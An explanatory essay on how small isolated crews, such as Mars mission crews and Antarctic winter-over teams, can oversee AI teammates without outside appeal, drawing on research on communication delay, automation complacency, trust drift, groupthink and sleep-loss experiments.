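# Oversight of AI by small isolated teams with no outside appeal

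## Overseeing an AI when there is nobody outside to ask

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Most oversight arrangements rely on a user, a senior reviewer for hard cases, engineers who track the system's error rate, and a regulator. A crew on its way to Mars, at an Antarctic station in winter, or on a ship far from port may have to do the whole job alone. Whether they can do it depends on the system, but also on how tired they are, how they handle disagreement, who outranks whom, and how months of living with the system have affected their trust in it.

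Suppose a crew of four is several months out from Earth, and carbon dioxide in the cabin is rising. The onboard AI attributes the rise to a failing valve in one of the two scrubbers, the units that strip carbon dioxide from the air. It recommends shutting that scrubber down and running the other at full load. Three of the crew are ready to do it. The fourth, who serviced both units last week, thinks a bad flow sensor has led the AI to pick the wrong one. If so, the crew is about to switch off its only working scrubber. They have perhaps half an hour before the air starts to impair them. They send the question to Earth, but a signal takes 20 minutes each way, so the earliest possible reply would arrive about ten minutes too late.

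The imaginary crew's assistant has a real counterpart in Daphne, a program that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and resolve life-support faults. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports that twelve people used Daphne in a laboratory, and then sixteen more used it in crews of four during 45-day stays in HERA, a NASA habitat for simulated missions. NASA's 2025 slides *From Space to Street* describe a similar plan, in which onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, the crew provides flexible problem-solving, and people on Earth manage "everything that is not urgent".

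A false alarm on the International Space Station illustrates how such a case can go when outside help is available. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) records that at 3:58 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015 the station's telemetry indicated a possible ammonia leak. The crew shut themselves into the Russian segment. According to collectSPACE's *Ammonia leak alarm on space station has crew evacuate to Russian segment* (2015), by 6 a.m. mission control was telling them that the alarm might be false and that experts were coming in to study the data. Ground teams traced the alarm to an erroneous signal from one computer relay box and restarted the box remotely. Early that afternoon two astronauts in masks went back in and found no ammonia. The ground diagnosed the fault, and the crew only had to shelter, wait and sample the air. Waiting is dangerous for the crew with the scrubbers, but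 it carried little risk for the station's crew because the Russian segment had food, a toilet and the spacecraft that could take them home.

### Isolation, appeal and override

An *isolated crew* is a small team that lives and works together for weeks or months and cannot easily leave or be relieved. By that standard the space station is a marginal case. In January 2026, NASA brought a crew home early over a medical concern, and they landed a week after it announced the decision (KEDT 2026). People who spend a winter at an inland Antarctic station (a *winter-over*) have no such option. The US NSF resupplies its South Pole station only from November to mid-February. The Antarctic Sun, the US Antarctic Program's newspaper, described one season in which 48 people there faced nine months without a flight. About 12 people spend the winter at Concordia, the French-Italian station on the East Antarctic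 plateau. ESA's *20 years in Antarctica* (2025) explains that no aircraft can reach them during the four months of polar night, and ENEA's *Space* gives their yearly isolation as nine months.

*Outside appeal* is the ability to put a doubt or dispute to someone outside the team and get an answer in time to act on it. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), NASA's safety rules for such vehicles, uses "time to effect" for how long a hazard takes to do its harm. If *t* is that time, *d* is the one-way signal delay and *a* is the time outsiders need to work out an answer, then a crew has outside appeal on a question only if 2*d* + *a* is less than *t*. The four astronauts have no outside appeal about the scrubber, but at the same distance they have plenty of time to get an answer about a slow coolant leak that won't matter until next week.

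An isolated team can still have someone outside to ask. ESA notes that science teams stay in close contact with the research doctor at Concordia all year, so the doctor can usually get a question answered even though nobody can fly in to help. Studies of polar winters are therefore good evidence about isolation but weaker evidence about having nobody to ask.

An *AI teammate* is an AI system that diagnoses, recommends or acts as part of the crew's work. The term describes the system's role, not its loyalty or judgement. Daphne is an AI teammate, but an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold is not.

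To *override* such a system is to reject, stop or reverse what it recommends or does. Bayt's rules require that the crew be able to override high-level automation manually unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Under the same rules, choosing from a menu offered by the automated guidance does not count as manual control of the spacecraft's steering. A crew that cannot agree does nothing if the AI only recommends, but leaves the AI's choice in force if the AI acts by itself.

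### The five steps of an override

A successful override needs all of the following:

1. Someone notices that the AI may be wrong.
2. That person says so.
3. They persuade the others, or have the authority to act without them.
4. The crew acts before the harm arrives.
5. Someone can do by hand the task that the AI had been doing.

NASA engineers have a similar sequence for equipment failures, which Buckland, Parisi and colleagues describe in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* as detecting the event, diagnosing it, deciding on an intervention and performing the work in time. The sequence treats the crew and its machines as a single unit, so it doesn't account for an astronaut who diagnoses the fault correctly but keeps quiet. A well-known philosophical account by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) has a similar gap. *On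 the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that overseers are effective if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The fourth astronaut could meet nearly all of these conditions and still fail, because changing the outcome depends on three colleagues who disagree. Theories of attention, trust, groups and rank help explain why people fail at different steps.

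The steps' chances of success also multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the whole override succeeds only about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Perfecting error detection alone would raise that to about 66%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is a reason to be wary of any remedy that improves only one step.

Noticing a wrong diagnosis is harder than the scrubber case suggests. Buckland and colleagues note that astronauts on the space station typically do not see the telemetry that ground monitors watch, because they are not expected to monitor it. Far from Earth, the crew would do nearly all of that monitoring, with help from intelligent onboard systems. If the system that filters the data also made the diagnosis, the crew can see evidence against the diagnosis only through the system they are supposed to be checking.

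Acting in time and working by hand both require people, and a small crew can run out of them. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) replayed the first two hours of a real 2013 cooling failure on the space station, with a crew of four and a 20-minute one-way communication delay. The crew would have to sort through about 30 alarms and start a restart procedure at once. One person would carry out the procedure while a second checked each step, as mission control does now, and the other two would decide which systems to shut down. That would leave nobody free to ask whether the original diagnosis was right.

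A crew that oversees an AI well has to accept its good advice as well as reject its bad advice. An astronaut who doubts the AI may be wrong, and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, overrode accurate outputs. The 2015 ammonia alarm was false, but an astronaut who ignored it would have risked six lives.

### What outsiders normally supply

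Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a set of layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or halts individual outputs. In the systemic layer, developers review performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. In their hospital example, front-line clinicians use the AI while a senior radiologist audits the results. An isolated crew can carry out only real-time oversight, and the same people both use and oversee the system. The missing outsiders would contribute five things.

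The most obvious thing mission control provides is expertise. Buckland and colleagues count more than 80 specialists on duty for the space station each day, with over 600 years of system-specific experience between them. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, astronauts relied heavily on the ground during significant anomalies. Over its life, the station has averaged 1.7 failures a year that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. It would probably have more, because the station had three or four a year when it was new.

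Outsiders also have independent data and fresh attention. During the 2013 cooling failure, engineers went through historical and manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. Four shifts of operators and engineers kept that investigation running around the clock for 12 days, whereas a crew of four has to sleep and has nobody to hand over to.

The remaining two, a ruling on disputes and protection for the person who dissents, are social. A case from Antarctica shows both, though it didn't involve AI. In early 2025, one of the nine people wintering at SANAE IV, the South African base, allegedly assaulted a colleague. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* describes an email in which a team member told the authorities that the man had attacked the base leader and made threats. If that is accurate, the most senior person on site was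 a party to the dispute, and nobody else there had the rank to settle it. According to SAnews' *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base* (2025), the responsible department in South Africa had professionals mediate remotely almost every day, arranged counselling and opened a labour-relations process. The team had full outside appeal without anyone being brought home. Someone who contradicts a commander about an AI's diagnosis faces a much milder conflict, but they too will have to live with the commander for months, and it probably helps to know that people elsewhere will hear both sides.

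### Delayed, rationed or cut

No equipment can shorten the communication delay caused by the distance to Mars. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated this delay for four possible routes by dividing the distance between Earth and the spacecraft by the speed of light. The one-way delay peaks at about 22 minutes and ranges from 15 to 21 minutes while the crew is at Mars. A question and its answer therefore take at least 30 to 42 minutes there, and about 44 minutes when the delay peaks.

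As communication delay grows, a crew loses some kinds of help from the ground well before others. According to Parisi and colleagues, ground controllers can no longer correct an astronaut's work as it happens once the round trip reaches 5 to 10 seconds. At one to five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, controllers can no longer run the vehicle continuously. These thresholds are estimates, because no crew has flown with a delay of more than about three seconds. Controllers can still help with planning and analysis, since neither needs a live conversation. The crew can therefore still use outside expertise and data for slow problems, such as a ruling on someone's conduct that can wait 40 minutes, but not for fast ones, such as deciding which scrubber to switch off.

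If the link is narrow or opens only for short periods, outsiders see only the summary that the crew or its software selects, so their data are no longer independent. If the only channel runs through the commander, a crew member who disagrees can tell outsiders only with the commander's consent. Crew members can also lose contact with each other. In the mission plan that McBrayer and colleagues analysed, two of the four astronauts go to the surface while two stay in orbit. From their sample landing site, direct contact between the pairs lasted just under eight hours at a time, with gaps of nearly 17 hours, unless other satellites relayed the signal. During those gaps, an astronaut with a doubt would have only one colleague to convince.

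A complete loss of contact removes all five kinds of help and leaves the crew with its training and whatever it carried on board. Every Mars mission in the same analysis loses contact once, for two to three weeks, when the Sun lies too close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. On long-stay missions this happens while the crew is at Mars, and on short-stay missions it happens about two months after departure. The length of the blackout depends on how easily solar interference disturbs the radio band. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could keep the crew and Earth in contact, but it would add about five minutes of delay each way.

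### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of research covers this situation, and each of the six relevant kinds has its own limitations. Theory explains why an overseer might fail and at which step, but not how often it happens. Laboratory experiments can establish causes, because researchers randomly assign who goes without sleep or gets a faulty aid, but the participants usually go home the same day. Field studies of polar crews capture months of real isolation, but with few people, no proper control group and seldom an AI to supervise. Simulated missions on Earth, or *analog missions*, combine confinement with controlled tasks, but the crews are small and know that help is nearby. These studies also leave gaps. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) found no qualifying study of problem-solving at the full 22-minute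 delay. Accident reports reconstruct in detail the decisions people made in real danger, but investigators write them mostly about crews that failed, so successful overrides go uncounted. Observation of AI systems already in use with remote teams shows what people do with the actual tools, but serious errors may be too rare for a short deployment to reveal how a crew would handle one.

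## Why supervision might fail: theories of attention, trust, groups and rank

Overseers have to check a system's work before they can object to it, and checking takes attention that other tasks also need. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated aids and argued that attention is central to two failures that researchers had mostly studied separately. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. *Automation bias* is using the system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. They found that complacency appears when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People probably neglect the automated task because skipping a check on it usually has no immediate visible consequences.

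Automation bias can lead to an *omission error*, in which people miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it. The crew with the scrubbers would make this error if they missed the rising carbon dioxide because the AI raised no alarm. Automation bias can also lead to a *commission error*, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The crew would make this error if they shut down their only working unit on the AI's advice even though the colleague who serviced it last week was telling them about the flow sensor.

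Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency when people have several tasks at once, which happens to a small crew whenever something goes wrong, as in the replayed cooling failure. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A crew out of contact has little but its training to rely on, so if those conclusions are right, telling astronauts before launch to stay sceptical will not do much.

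Checking less can be reasonable, though. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, mention the possibility that an operator who seldom checks a reliable system is weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a fault, and may have the balance about right. Whether that operator is complacent depends on the system's real error rate, which an isolated crew may have no good way to find out.

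### What a tired crew lets slip

The psychologist Robert Hockey's *compensatory control model* explains how a tired crew can look competent. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the model as having two levels of control. A person doing a well-learned task under little stress relies on automatic control, which doesn't draw on limited resources. When the demands exceed what automatic control can handle, an internal "effort monitor" detects the gap and a higher, supervisory level takes over. The person may then put in extra effort to keep the main task going. Effort is limited, so this works only for a while, and long or intense stress can eventually impair performance on the main task too.

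Before that happens, strain has other harmful effects, which Hockey called latent decrements. People neglect tasks at the edge of their attention and use less demanding strategies, such as rules of thumb, for anything that isn't the main job. The same review suggests that changes in mood and breakdowns in teamwork may also be latent decrements. *Hybrid Framework of Fatigue* (2024) describes the trade-off as motivational, in that people under strain put the goal first and sacrifice comfort and good mood.

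The model predicts that fatigue in an isolated crew will be hard to see from the outside. The crew will keep the station running and finish the experiments but stop double-checking the AI's diagnoses. If fatigue also harms teamwork, it weakens two steps in overriding the AI, because a tired astronaut is less likely to notice an error and perhaps less willing to argue about it.

*The Impact of Sleep Disruption on Complex Cognitive Tasks*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues, found that performance on complex tasks declines over consecutive hours awake and over consecutive days of short sleep. Performance is worse when people spend four hours or less in bed, and at the low point of the body's daily rhythm. Even so, complex tasks appeared to suffer less than simple ones, which would fit Hockey's model if people put extra effort into demanding work and let dull work slip. A bad night's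 sleep may therefore impair an overseer's ability to watch a gauge for early signs of trouble more than their ability to work out why a diagnosis is wrong. But overseers only start working out what is wrong with a diagnosis after something has made them suspicious.

### How trust grows on errors nobody noticed

For Lee and See, trust is an attitude: a person expects someone or something else to help them reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An astronaut may trust the AI but not use it because switching it on takes too long, or distrust it but use it anyway because they trust themselves even less. Lee and See report that people tend to choose manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low, and automation when the reverse is true. A crew that hasn't run a system by hand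 for six months may therefore lose self-confidence and rely on the AI more, even if they trust it no more than before.

*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its actual reliability. Lee and See also describe the accuracy of trust in terms of its resolution and specificity. With good resolution, large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part of the system according to how well that part works, for example relying on the AI to find stuck valves but not to spot bad sensors. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability as they happen. A crew with the right average level of trust could still make the wrong decision about the scrubber if the AI works well overall but badly on that problem.

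Trust and checking also affect each other. People monitor a highly trusted system less often, so, as Lee and See point out, their trust may keep growing even if faults occasionally occur. Distrust can also sustain itself. If the crew stops using an AI that operates equipment, they won't see evidence that it has improved. On Earth a vendor or an engineer might persuade them to try it again, but in isolation both patterns can continue for months.

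Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put the growth of trust into a form that makes the problem easy to calculate. They represent a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

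trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds an amount *s* to α, and each failure adds an amount *f* to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed beforehand.

Suppose a crew begins with one notional success and one notional failure, so trust is 0.5, and let *s* and *f* both equal 1. The AI then makes 98 recommendations that all seem to work, so α is 99, β is 1, and trust is 99/100, or 0.99. If five of the 98 were errors that nobody noticed, perhaps because a backup unit covered for them, the true record is 93 successes and 5 failures, which gives 94/100, or 0.94.

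The gap of 0.05 means that the crew expects one error in 100 recommendations when the record supports six. Suppose the burden of checking a recommendation is 3% of the harm from an undetected error (another invented figure). Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 3%. A crew that believes the chance is 1% will sensibly stop checking, even though the true record would justify continuing. This is *trust drift*, a gradual change in trust not explained by any change in the system's reliability. Nothing in the model corrects it, because β increases only when somebody notices a failure. Ordinarily, developers would review the logs and find the five missed errors. Without that outside review, the gap stays unless the consequences surface or the crew audits its own records.

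Guo and Yang's example of a failure unintentionally illustrates the same point. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has since moved, and the person discovers the mistake on arriving at the surgery. Discovering the mistake this way depends on having a surgery outside the home to go to.

Long experience also makes trust slow to change. If a crew member's trust starts at 0.5, seeing one failure lowers it to 0.33. After 98 apparent successes, one noticed failure lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98. If a sensor starts to decay in month eight, the crew will treat the first bad diagnosis as a fluke, which is reasonable given the record they have seen.

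The model can also predict too little trust. In the data Guo and Yang used, *f* was generally larger than *s*, meaning that a failure lowered people's trust more than a success raised it. If a system has constant reliability *r* and the person sees every outcome, trust settles at *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). With the weights from one of their illustrations, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at only 0.78. The same person might therefore trust too little in a laboratory with instant feedback and too much on a spacecraft, where most errors stay hidden and so do not lower trust.

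It is unclear how far the model can be trusted over a whole mission. Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. Its predictions differed from people's reported trust by 0.072 on average, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Many participants behaved roughly as the equations require, but some participants' trust rose and fell unpredictably, and four reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang note that the model assumes constant reliability and immediate knowledge of each outcome, and that an hour is short. The study is good evidence of how people adjust their trust in response to feedback, but any conclusion about the effect of never receiving that feedback is an inference.

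Choosing suspicious people for a crew may make its oversight worse. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent detected 53% of automation failures when the system's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using.

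### When trust passes between colleagues

Crew members talk to each other, so one person's experience with the AI affects everyone's trust. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the beta model to cover this. If a colleague reports more trust in a robot than you have, the model increases your α, and if the colleague reports less, it increases your β. The increase is the difference between the two trust levels, multiplied by how much you trust the colleague and by a constant for how readily you learn from others.

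An experiment tested the extended trust model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each of 15 sessions, the partners told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used. Including this second-hand experience cut the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. The experiment required participants to exchange ratings and paid them by team performance, so it can't show how often a crew would share ratings unprompted.

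In this model, a colleague's warning does little to lower trust built on a long record. Suppose the crew member whose trust has reached 0.99 trusts a colleague at 0.8, and that colleague reports a trust of only 0.5. If the learning constant is 1, β rises from 1 to about 1.39, and the crew member's trust falls from 0.99 to 0.986. Trust would fall further in people who learn more readily from others, but the colleague needs evidence about this particular fault as well as a general unease. If all four crew members have drifted to 0.99, there are no differences between them, so discussion does not change their trust.

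Guo and colleagues also assume that people report their trust truthfully, but rank and the wish to get along both give crew members reasons not to.

### Four people and one display

The usual argument for having several overseers is that one will catch what the others miss. That depends on whether they can miss different things. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of noticing an error by the AI. If they notice independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7^4, or 24%, so someone notices 76% of the time. If all four rely on the same display, and it either reveals the error to everyone or hides it from everyone, the chance that someone notices is 30%, the same as for one person.

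For the later steps of an override, we can assume a 0.6 chance that someone who has noticed speaks up, a 0.6 chance that the others believe them, and a 0.8 chance that the crew acts in time. These numbers, like the 0.3, are assumptions chosen to show the structure. We also assume that the crew can do the job by hand afterwards.

| Step reached | Crew members notice independently | All notice or all miss |
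|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 76% | 30% |
| Someone speaks up (0.6) | 46% | 18% |
| The others believe it (0.6) | 27% | 11% |
| The crew acts in time (0.8) | 22% | 9% |

Even the better crew corrects fewer than one error in four. If the crew with the shared display were perfectly frank and perfectly persuasive, with both 0.6s raised to 1, it would still correct only 24% of errors. In this example, a separate source of evidence helps about as much as removing every social obstacle.

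The table somewhat understates the chances of the crew with the shared display, because when all four notice, any of them might speak. If each person who notices decides separately whether to say so, the final figures become about 26% for the other crew and 14% for the crew with the shared display. The shared display still lowers the crew's chances by nearly half, and the assumption of separate decisions fails when colleagues watch each other's faces before speaking.

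*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own, especially when nobody can tell who contributed what. Checking an AI's output is likely to invite it, since a check that finds nothing leaves no trace. If knowing that three others are also watching halves each person's chance of noticing a problem, from 0.3 to 0.15, the independent crew notices 48% of the time instead of 76%. That is a serious loss, but the crew still does better than a single careful overseer, who notices 30% of the time. Loafing would have to push each person's chance below about 0.09 before the crew did worse. With a shared display, the crew's chance is only 30% to begin with, so any loafing that affects everyone makes it worse than a single careful overseer.

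Lee and See report an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. Trust had more influence on the decision to hand over to the controller than to the supposed operator. One explanation is that people see themselves as finally responsible when they work with a machine but see responsibility as shared when they work with a person. If so, an overseer might feel fully responsible for an AI's mistakes when working alone but not in a crew of four. Experimenters have tested two-person crews to see whether a second person helps.

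### Contradicting someone who outranks you

An *authority gradient* is a difference in rank or standing that makes it harder for one person to contradict another. Suppose a junior crew member thinks there is a chance *p* that the AI is wrong and a chance *q* that the others will act on a warning. If the error would do harm *H*, speaking up is worth about *p* × *q* × *H* to them. In a simple model, they speak up if this is greater than *c*, the embarrassment or damage to a relationship that they would suffer for it. A steep gradient makes speaking up less likely because it lowers *q* and raises *c*.

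Months of living together probably raise *c* further, but *H* may include the junior's own life, which matters far more than avoiding an awkward conversation. If people reasoned this way, rank would do little to silence a junior who was fairly sure that the crew was about to suffocate. It would do more to silence doubts about small errors, such as a mislabelled reading or a slightly odd recommendation that turned out not to matter. These errors ought to add to everyone's β, so if they go unmentioned, rank could speed up trust drift without any dramatic confrontation.

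Challenging the AI's advice is also harder once the commander has accepted it, because the doubter then contradicts the commander as well as the machine. A commander who notices the error can order an override without persuading anyone. A clear hierarchy therefore helps when the commander spots the error, and the crew's chances of correcting it depend partly on who happens to notice it.

Culture affects how steep the gradient is. Lee and See note that societies differ in *power distance*, roughly how much people depend on and defer to authority, and that this can influence how trust develops. They advise rechecking findings about trust in automation before applying them to another culture. A result from students in one country may therefore describe only some members of a multinational crew.

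### Janis on groupthink, and the dispute over the evidence

Irving Janis, an American psychologist, introduced his theory of *groupthink*, a group's suppression of doubt for the sake of agreement, in 1971. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis developed the idea from four American policy disasters: the failure to defend Pearl Harbor, the crossing into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two decisions that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

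Janis thought cohesion was the main danger. In a passage reproduced in Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, he wrote that the risk to independent critical thinking grows with the "amiability and esprit de corps" of a policy-making group. His first list of causes also included insulation from outside opinion, a leader who isn't impartial, and the lack of a methodical way to make decisions. He later added like-minded members, high stress from an external threat, and low self-esteem. According to an article in *The Psychologist*, Janis argued that the stress of vital, emotional issues leads people to avoid unwelcome thoughts, so they search less carefully, distort the meaning of warnings and rationalise.

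An isolated crew can meet most of those conditions before anyone has made a mistake. Mission planners select people who will get on, train them together and send them somewhere dangerous, where distance insulates them from outsiders. If Janis was right, groupthink is especially likely at a polar station or on a Mars ship.

The evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is thin, considering how famous the theory is. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called it "at best, mixed". *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical investigations. According to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, and the experimental results were mixed. Esser cites a 1990 review by Park in which most studies only partly supported the hypotheses they tested.

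Later studies have found little support for cohesion, the cause of groupthink that Janis stressed most, and more for insulation. Esser describes a study in which Tetlock and colleagues (1992) scored published accounts of ten historical decisions against descriptions of ideal types of group. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the pressure for agreement, but the study found no support for cohesion or a provocative situation as causes. When McCauley (1989) re-examined Janis's cases, the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and like-minded members.

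That result is worrying for isolated crews, but it rests on eight decisions, nearly all of which Janis had used to build the theory. Counting the causes also doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. In McCauley's analysis, the successful missile crisis decision had five of the eight possible causes, as did the Bay of Pigs, while Pearl Harbor had only three. These studies also depend on accounts by people who knew how each decision turned out, and that knowledge is likely to affect what a writer notices about the meeting where it was made.

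One case suggests that procedure may matter more than circumstances. Neck and Moorhead (1992), whose study Esser summarises, examined the trial of the car maker John DeLorean. They found no symptoms of groupthink, although five of Janis's causes were present, and credited this mainly to a methodical way of reaching decisions. This is a single case, but a crew far from Earth could adopt such a procedure more easily than it could reduce its isolation.

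It is also unclear whether a crew's insulation is the kind Janis meant. The advisers he studied could have consulted outsiders but didn't, whereas a crew on Mars wants an answer and can't get it in time. The crew lacks the information an outsider would bring, but it hasn't necessarily decided that it doesn't need any, and it may even be more alert to what it is missing.

McCauley's most useful distinction for oversight is between people who go along in public while privately disagreeing and people who have been persuaded. He put two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, in the first category and the other four in the second. A commander who asks each person for a private judgement may recover the fourth astronaut's doubt about the flow sensor if the astronaut is only going along, but not if the astronaut has been persuaded and no longer has that doubt.

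### Where the predictions conflict

Hockey's model can support opposite forecasts about fatigue, because it does not specify which task a crew member will regard as the main one. If the crew treats checking the AI as a side task, tired people will check less to protect their main task. If checking is the main task, they should put extra effort into it, and someone who knows they slept badly might check more than usual. A tired astronaut who has lost faith in their own judgement also has a reason to lean on the AI, even if they have the energy to check it. Experimenters have compared sleep-deprived and rested people supervising the same automated aid, and the remedy depends on the result. If fatigue reduces checking, the crew needs rest before it needs better displays. If tired people check more but run out of effort for the rest of the job, the greater risk comes when they return to manual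 control.

Predictions about cohesion also conflict. Janis expected friendly groups to silence dissent, but friendship could also make disagreeing less risky for a junior who is sure of the commander's goodwill. The trust model of Guo and colleagues allows for either result, because people who trust each other more are more effective at passing on both well-founded doubt and unfounded confidence. Much may depend on whom the crew is attached to. Esser describes a sociometric study by Raven (1974), which found that loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong held Nixon's circle together during Watergate, although its members had little liking for one another. He also cites 't Hart (1990), who argued from the Iran–Contra affair that strong ties to a leader produce "anticipatory compliance", in which people give way before anyone has asked them to. A crew whose members like one another and a crew devoted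 to its commander might give the same answers on a cohesion questionnaire but behave quite differently when one member thinks the AI has picked the wrong scrubber.

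## Experiments on one person supervising an automated aid: sleep loss and growing trust

An experiment in Berlin tested whether tired people rely more on an automated aid, using a simulated life-support system much like the one in the scrubber example. Sleepy people checked the aid more carefully than rested people did, and fewer of them followed its first wrong diagnosis. Papers on medical AI state the opposite as background. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* says that fatigue makes complacency worse.

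### One night without sleep

Thirty-two engineering students supervised the simulation twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., when the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half did the day session first. The software kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within range until a part such as a valve broke. An alarm light then came on and an automated aid named a cause. Before ordering a repair, the student could check that diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. A correct order cleared the fault in a minute. After a wrong order, the light stayed red and the student had to keep the air breathable by hand until they found the real cause.

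Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked alone in the first and last blocks and had the aid in the middle three. For half the students, the aid only diagnosed faults, while for the other half it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. All the students had four hours of training and passed a skill test, and the experimenters warned them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it. Over the two sessions, the aid gave 36 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one.

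Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. The students also checked the correct diagnoses more thoroughly at night, taking 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 by day, and opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92%. Slowness may account for part of the extra three seconds, but it doesn't explain why they opened more readings. Checking clearly helped students catch the wrong diagnosis. The seven daytime students who followed it had opened about 62% of the readings needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them.

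This fits the compensatory control model if the students treated checking the aid as part of the main task, as the training and the warning probably led them to do. They rated their effort higher at night. The researchers suggest that sleepy people guard against their own mistakes, or that checking gives them something to do to stay awake. The second explanation is less reassuring for an isolated crew, because it would apply on a quiet night watch but not in an emergency, when everyone has too much to do.

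The extra care hurt performance on one side task, in which the students confirmed a communications link by clicking an icon as soon as it appeared. By day they did this faster with the aid, but at night they got slower as the session went on, even with it. Performance on a second side task, noting the carbon dioxide level every minute, didn't measurably decline.

The other problem appeared when students returned to manual control. Those who had used the more automated aid found faults more slowly at night than by day, while those whose aid only diagnosed faults showed no such slowing. The evidence is borderline, because the effect on fault-finding speed only just reached statistical significance and the effect on keeping oxygen in range fell short of it. If the effect is real, a tired crew with a very capable AI might be good at rejecting a bad diagnosis but poor at the manual work that has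 to follow.

The 7 to 1 contrast is based on only eight errors. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if sleep made no difference. If one more sleepy student had followed the wrong advice, the figure would be 11%, and if one fewer rested student had, it would be 8%. The two groups were also different people, who had done their two sessions in opposite orders. The finding that people opened more readings at night is more reliable because it compares the same students in both states, but the difference is only five percentage points.

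In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used the same simulator, with no sleep loss, and gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid. Eighteen of them (43%) followed its first wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The daytime rate of 7 in 16 therefore looks normal. But in a second experiment, one group of 22 made only three such errors, too few to distinguish that rate from the 1 in 16 found after sleep loss. The evidence is fairly good that one lost night did not make students in the sleep study more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but much weaker that it made them several times better at catching the error.

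### More checking, no better diagnosis

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* reports a NASA-funded experiment by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues that used the same simulator but varied only the time of day. Forty-nine people did the task at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., and nobody had to stay up all night. As in Berlin, the people working at the sleepier hour watched the system more closely. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, the 5 a.m. group also took more diagnostic steps than they had when it was right, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

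The extra steps did not help them find the fault. When the aid first failed, only about 17% of repair orders were correct, with no detectable difference between morning and afternoon. The figure had been 89% when the aid was right, and it was 66% for a later fault that people handled without the aid. Clegg and colleagues write that the early-morning group's engagement served them well, but the study's accuracy figures don't support this.

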